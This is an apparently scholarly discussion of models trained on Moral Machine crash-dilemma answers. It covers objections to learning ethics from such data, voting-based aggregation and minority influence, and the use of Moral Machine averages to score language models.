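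The result on children is harder to explain. In the experiment, participants chose between a child and an old person, or between the same two with an adult added to each side. If the penalty for crossing illegally applies once to a whole group, as in Agrawal and colleagues' model, the two adults cancel out. In the 2018 model, the penalty grows with the number of people crossing on red, so the model can predict the lower support for the child's side when an adult is added. It also predicts a shift the other way when the child's side is crossing legally, but the experiment found no significant change in seven of the eight comparisons where the child's side was not breaking the law.

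A pooled additive model can also fail when every individual's utilities are additive, so its results may not apply to individuals. Suppose 80% of respondents care only about saving humans over animals, while the other 20% always save whoever is crossing legally and prefer humans when there is no signal. Each person's utilities can be additive. Without a signal, everyone saves a human over a cat. If one of two humans is crossing illegally, 40% save that person, since those who ignore the signal are evenly split. A pooled additive model would infer an overwhelming preference for humans and a mild penalty for illegal crossing. It would therefore predict that nearly everyone saves a jaywalker over a cat crossing legally, when 20% would save the cat. The error in this invented case runs in the opposite direction from the one with the pregnant woman. Adding the problem types to a model with individual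 weights would test additivity more directly.

A more recent neural network reaches about the same accuracy. Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, trained a small transformer (the type of network behind large language models) with two layers and about 104,000 parameters. They used 5.4 million answers from people who had filled in the Moral Machine's survey, and held back 1.7 million unique scenarios for validation. The network predicted 77.1% of the choices, and the best larger version they tried predicted 77.5%.

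Goel and colleagues also derived a weight for each character from the trained network and added up the weights on each side. Picking the side with the higher total matched the network's output in 92% of 350,000 test scenarios, while always picking the more common side would have matched it in 78%. Even a network that could learn interactions therefore behaves much like a weighted sum in most scenarios.

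These percentages cannot be compared directly with the results of Kim and colleagues. The studies used different subsets of the data, and the pooled models learned from millions of answers, while the 2018 model learned from at most 1,024. The 2018 model also predicts a particular person's choices from eight of that person's earlier answers, whereas the pooled models predict what people in general will choose.

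This difference matters because pooled models, which make the same prediction for every respondent, are already close to their maximum accuracy. Even a complex pooled model can do no better than predict the majority's choice in each dilemma. Agrawal and colleagues calculated that this would be right 80.4% of the time in their larger dataset. The true limit is probably somewhat lower, because they computed the majorities from the same answers they were predicting. Any further gain has to come from information about the person answering, which the hierarchical model tries to infer from a few of their choices.

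## Objections to learning ethics from crash dilemmas

Critics of the Moral Machine have questioned whether people's answers reflect what they value. If they don't, predicting the answers is not useful for value learning. Critics have also questioned whether people's values are a reasonable guide to what is right, which they would need to be before a car should act on them.

### Whether the answers are considered judgments

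The Moral Machine is a game that people choose to play. Sivill asks whether players take it seriously, whether some get bored partway through, and whether they understand that researchers use their answers. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, adds that people in countries with easy internet access have disproportionate influence. Reweighting the sample could correct for country or age, but not for differences between people who seek out such a game and people who don't.

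Careless clicking is a limited problem for the 2018 model because the model allows for noisy answers. A more serious problem would be careful people giving different answers on different days. The Moral Machine data cannot show whether this happens, because hardly anyone sees the same scenario twice.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, studied the question by asking people online which of two patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed in features such as years of life gained, time on the waiting list and obesity. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs came up twice per session, with the layout shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognize.

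The analysis covers the 52 participants who gave at least 300 answers. On three pairs that nearly everyone agreed about, they chose their usual patient at least 99% of the time. On three controversial pairs, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. Only five people never changed an answer on any of the six pairs. Even a perfect model of these participants would therefore mispredict about 13% of their answers on the controversial pairs.

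The 2018 model can accommodate much of this. Its logistic rule makes answers less predictable when two options have similar utilities, which is where Boerstler and colleagues found most of the instability. They fitted weights for each participant with a Bradley-Terry model, which uses the same logistic rule. On the controversial pairs, participants were more consistent when the two patients' weighted scores were further apart (a correlation of 0.43). Participants also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, which fits the response-time pattern in the 2018 paper.

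The researchers also trained a separate logistic model on each session and compared the models' predictions for all 5.76 million possible pairs. Two models of the same person agreed on 83% of pairs on average. For simulated participants who followed a fixed rule without error, agreement was 89%, so much of the disagreement comes from having only 60 answers per session. The remaining gap could mean that people's weights changed between sessions, but it could also be ordinary noise around stable weights, since the simulated participants made no mistakes. A Moral Machine session has only 13 answers, so anyone who wanted a car to act on a person's inferred weights should probably question that person again on another day.

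### Forced choices and equal treatment

The Moral Machine doesn't let users choose that the car should ignore age or gender. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the lack of this option produces much of the apparent preference for treating people unequally.

Researchers randomly assigned 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to one of two groups. The first group had to choose, for example, between cars that kill elderly people to save children and cars that do the reverse. The second group could also choose cars that treat both equally. The forced choices closely matched the Moral Machine's global results, but most people chose equal treatment when they could. On gender, 87.7% of the first group chose to save women over men, while 97.9% of the second group chose equal treatment. A pooled logistic model fitted to the forced answers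 would infer a utility difference of about 2.0 between a woman and a man, whereas equal treatment implies a difference of zero.

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) object to the wording because the first two options mention killing and the third does not. They suggest an equally accurate alternative, in which the car would "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", and expect fewer people to choose it. They also point out that Moral Machine scenarios vary in at least two respects, so users who think age should not count can ignore it and decide on other grounds.

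Bigman and Gray had anticipated the first point. In a second study, with 843 Americans, the third option had the car decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Awad and colleagues note that support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, so the wording mattered. But 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore gender, 88.8% fitness and 84.7% social status. Lawfulness was the exception, as 53.1% wanted to spare people who obey the law. In a third study, 89.9% of 993 participants preferred a car that considers only the structure of the situation, such as the number of lives, to one that also considers personal features.

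After the 13 dilemmas, Awad and colleagues let Moral Machine users open a page with nine sliders, one for each preference, where the midpoint meant equal treatment. Among 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, the preferences for humans, more lives, the young and lawful pedestrians remained strong. For gender and fitness, the most common setting was equality, in line with the weak preferences in the dilemmas. The two sets of answers clearly conflicted only on social status, where users favored high-status characters in the dilemmas but chose equality on the slider.

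The sliders started at preferences estimated from each user's dilemma answers, which may have pulled the final settings toward those answers. Even so, the two research teams disagree less than their exchange suggests. Both find that people usually choose equal treatment by gender, fitness and status when they have that option. The main dispute is over age, since about 80% of participants in Bigman and Gray's first study chose equal treatment, while slider users clearly favored the young.

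The 2018 model's weights on executives or homeless people may describe biases that respondents would reject if asked. The model also cannot identify a principled belief in equality, because it assigns a near-zero weight on age both to people who deliberately ignore age and to people who never thought about it.

### Rare crashes and uncertain outcomes

Crashes are rare, and crashes in which a car can choose its victims are even rarer. As LaCroix notes, this leaves a learning system with few real examples. The Moral Machine also removes the uncertainty of a real crash. Its users know exactly who will die on each side, and they know that one character is a doctor and another a criminal.

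A real car's software may not even be able to identify a person with certainty. LaCroix cites the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving car hit in 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software had alternately classified her as a vehicle, a person and another object, and it did not account for jaywalking pedestrians.

The Moral Machine's creators reply that cars divide risk among road users in ordinary driving too. A car that moves left to give a cyclist more room gets closer to oncoming traffic, which slightly raises the risk to its passengers. Such a choice seldom hurts anyone, but over many millions of trips these choices affect who gets hurt.

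This makes the subject less exotic, but it does not show that the 2018 weights apply to it. The obvious way to extend them is to multiply the value of each life by the probability of losing it. A respondent who values saving a pedestrian twice as much as saving a passenger would then accept up to two units of risk to a passenger to remove one unit from a pedestrian. But the respondents only chose between certain deaths, and they may think differently about small risks. Most of the weights would also be of little use in ordinary driving, because a car can rarely detect anyone's occupation when it adjusts how much room to leave. The weights on passengers and on legal and illegal crossing would be more relevant.

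### From preferences to right answers

An accurate account of people's moral preferences would still not show that those preferences are right. LaCroix argues that using trolley problems to test whether a machine is ethical misunderstands what the problems are for. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967 in a discussion of abortion. Philosophers compare variants of the case, such as diverting the trolley and pushing someone in front of it, and look for a principle that would explain why people judge them differently. They conclude only that if someone has these intuitions, the principle may explain them.

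On this view, a dilemma by design has no correct answer to train a machine on or score it against. A machine learning benchmark combines a dataset with a measure of performance. With Moral Machine data, that measure is how closely a system's decisions match people's answers. LaCroix calls it a category mistake to treat this as a measure of how ethical the system is. LaCroix also warns that a company could call its car ethical because it scores well on such a test.

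LaCroix lists the 2018 paper among the examples because Kim and colleagues evaluated their model on Moral Machine data. This seems too strong as a criticism of that evaluation. Kim and colleagues tested whether the model predicts a respondent's choices, and that question does have a correct answer. The objection applies when someone builds the inferred weights into a car on the assumption that they are moral.

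Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, make the same distinction in a direct critique of the 2018 model. (Tae Wan Kim, the first author, is not the Richard Kim who led the 2018 paper.) They see no fallacy in using the model to summarize cultural preferences, but they say it would be a fallacy to conclude from those preferences alone that a car ought to follow them. One could add the premise that machines ought to reflect the values people display, but they reject it because whole societies have condoned slavery and racism.

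Kim, Donaldson and Hooker's main example is a culture that values the lives of an ethnic minority less. If a model learned this preference, cars that used it would have the same bias. The Moral Machine avoids the problem by leaving race and ethnicity out of its scenarios, but they point out that this is itself an ethical choice that does not come from the data. They also warn against confusing two meanings of utility. For a utilitarian philosopher, utility is something good in itself, such as happiness. In the 2018 model, it only measures what a respondent prefers, which may come from prejudice.

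They would still let machines learn from observation. In their proposal, ethical principles determine the conditions an action must meet to be right, and observing people helps establish whether those conditions are met.

Someone who thinks there are no objective moral facts could reply that public acceptance is the closest thing to a moral standard that anyone can measure. LaCroix accepts this but thinks it misses the point, because researchers often present a sociological fact as a moral one. LaCroix and Luccioni later argued in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025) that no benchmark for ethics is possible and that researchers should talk about values instead, which would force them to say whose values they mean.

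In their reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad and colleagues defend a more modest use of the data. They argue that policymakers benefit from knowing citizens' preferences, partly because some kinds of fatal crash could offend the public and derail the industry. They do not expect policymakers to adopt every preference, and they think it extremely unlikely that anyone would propose discriminating by social status.

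Bigman and Gray cite Rule 9 of Germany's 2017 ethics code for automated driving, which rejects distinguishing between potential victims by personal features. Twelve of the 18 features in the 2018 model are of this kind, covering gender, age, infancy, pregnancy, build and social role. Rule 7, by contrast, agrees with the public's preference for humans over animals, as *What should AI see?* (2022) notes.

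A designer who followed the code could estimate all 18 weights and set those twelve to zero before a car used them. Including the twelve in the estimation would keep a respondent's preference for children, for example, from distorting the weight on passengers. Policymakers could then use the survey results to see that Guideline 9 conflicts with a strong public preference for saving the young, and that they may have to explain or reconsider the guideline.

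### Whose weights count

To combine people's weights into one rule, Kim and colleagues point to Noothigattu and colleagues, whose *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* uses 18,254,285 Moral Machine choices by 1,303,778 people. The system has four steps:

1. Collect each voter's choices between pairs of outcomes.
2. Learn a model of each voter's preferences.
3. Combine these into one model by averaging the voters' weights.
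4. When a dilemma arises, choose the outcome that the combined model ranks highest.

In the last step, the system picks the outcome with the highest utility in the combined model, without holding an actual vote. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, with the noise distributions they consider, this outcome is also a winner under many common voting rules, so the system is fast and its designers don't have to choose among those rules. Noothigattu and colleagues would use it only after every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law gives no answer. To support combining views, they quote an argument from an earlier paper by Conitzer and colleagues that individual moral mistakes may cancel out.

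Averaging weights can leave a minority with less than its share of influence, however. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, show this with two groups whose members all agree among themselves. If the minority's share of the population is $\alpha$ and the two groups' weights are $w_D$ (minority) and $w_A$ (majority), the combined weights are

$$w_C \propto \alpha\,w_D + (1-\alpha)\,w_A$$

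They treat each list of weights as an arrow of length one. The angle between two arrows measures disagreement, from 0°, where the groups agree on every choice, to 180°, where they agree on none. The combined arrow lies between the two groups' arrows. The share of disputes the minority wins is the angle between the combined arrow and the majority's, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows. For a minority of 30%, this gives the following results.

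| Angle between the groups | Choices in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

The minority therefore loses most when it disagrees most with the majority. Voters can make this worse by exaggerating. Whatever weights the minority reports, the majority can report weights that bring the average back to what it wants. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever there is a stable outcome, in which neither group gains by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. If the groups are nearly opposed and similar in size, there is no stable outcome. Moral Machine users had little reason to exaggerate, but that could change if a government announced that the answers would be used to program cars.

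Real groups are not uniform, and this simple case is meant to make the problem visible. The 2018 model's weights are larger for people who answer consistently, so a plain average would give those people more influence. If the group is a country, the model's pull toward the group norm would also make a minority within it look more like the majority before any vote took place.

The alternatives also have problems. Taking the median of each weight makes it harder for one voter to manipulate the result, but in the two-group case the majority wins every dispute even if everyone is honest. Following one randomly chosen person gives each group a chance of deciding in proportion to its size and no reason to lie, but it leaves life-and-death policy to a lottery. Feffer and colleagues conclude that better voting rules will not be enough and that people with conflicting values may also need ways to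 debate them.

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which policies a society should consider acceptable, without picking a single winner. One of their datasets comes from the Moral Machine. Citing Kim and colleagues, they treat each of 137 countries as a voter with 24 weights, but they fit a separate Bradley-Terry model to each country instead of using a hierarchical model. They then generate random policies, each also a list of 24 numbers, and calculate which ones each country would approve.

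One of Dong and colleagues' rules lets a minority block a policy if all its members disapprove of it and rank it low enough. For example, a fifth of the voters can block a policy if they all prefer more than 80% of the alternatives to it. This protects minorities, but in all 60 Moral Machine elections that Dong and colleagues simulated, the rule accepted policies without majority approval. They propose a variant in which a coalition's blocking power depends on its size relative to the number of voters who approve the policy. The variant guarantees that at least half of the voters approve every accepted policy, and small minorities keep roughly the same power to block.

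The extra protection was unnecessary on the Moral Machine data. Simple majority approval never accepted a policy that a minority could have blocked under the first rule, but it did in 37 of 60 simulated elections on kidney allocation. Every Moral Machine election also had at least one policy that all 137 countries approved. This is probably because the voters are national averages, which resemble one another much more than individuals do. A minority within a country has no vote in this setup, so the result provides little evidence about whether majority rule would treat it fairly.

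### Moral Machine averages as a yardstick for language models

Researchers now also use Moral Machine results to assess language models. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave dilemmas to 75 model configurations with 270 million to one trillion parameters. Most configurations answered 10,000 dilemmas, but those that reason at length before answering got 5,000. Takemoto estimated how much nine factors, such as age and lawfulness, changed each configuration's choices. A configuration's score is the distance between its nine estimates and the human averages from the original experiment.

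Larger models were closer to the human averages. A tenfold increase in size reduced the distance by about 21%, and size accounted for half of the variation between models. Extended reasoning also brought models closer, especially small ones. Takemoto describes this as an improvement in moral judgment but acknowledges that the dilemmas have no objectively correct answers.

The forced-choice objection fully applies here too, because the human averages come from people who could not ask for equal treatment. If a language model ignored age on principle but matched people on everything else, its distance from them would be 0.49, the full size of the human preference for the young, which would count as poor alignment. LaCroix's argument also applies, because a smaller distance means that a model answers more like the average respondent, not that it answers better.

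The problem of whose values count is arguably worse here than in the 2018 model, because the test uses a single global average and no groups. A language model would lose points for closely matching respondents in Japan, where the preference for the young is much weaker. Unstable answers matter less, because random changes of mind largely cancel out over millions of decisions. Bias from the self-selection of players remains. The rarity of such crashes is also less of a problem for a test that involves no driving, but it is unclear how well a language model's answers about failed brakes predict its advice on other moral questions.
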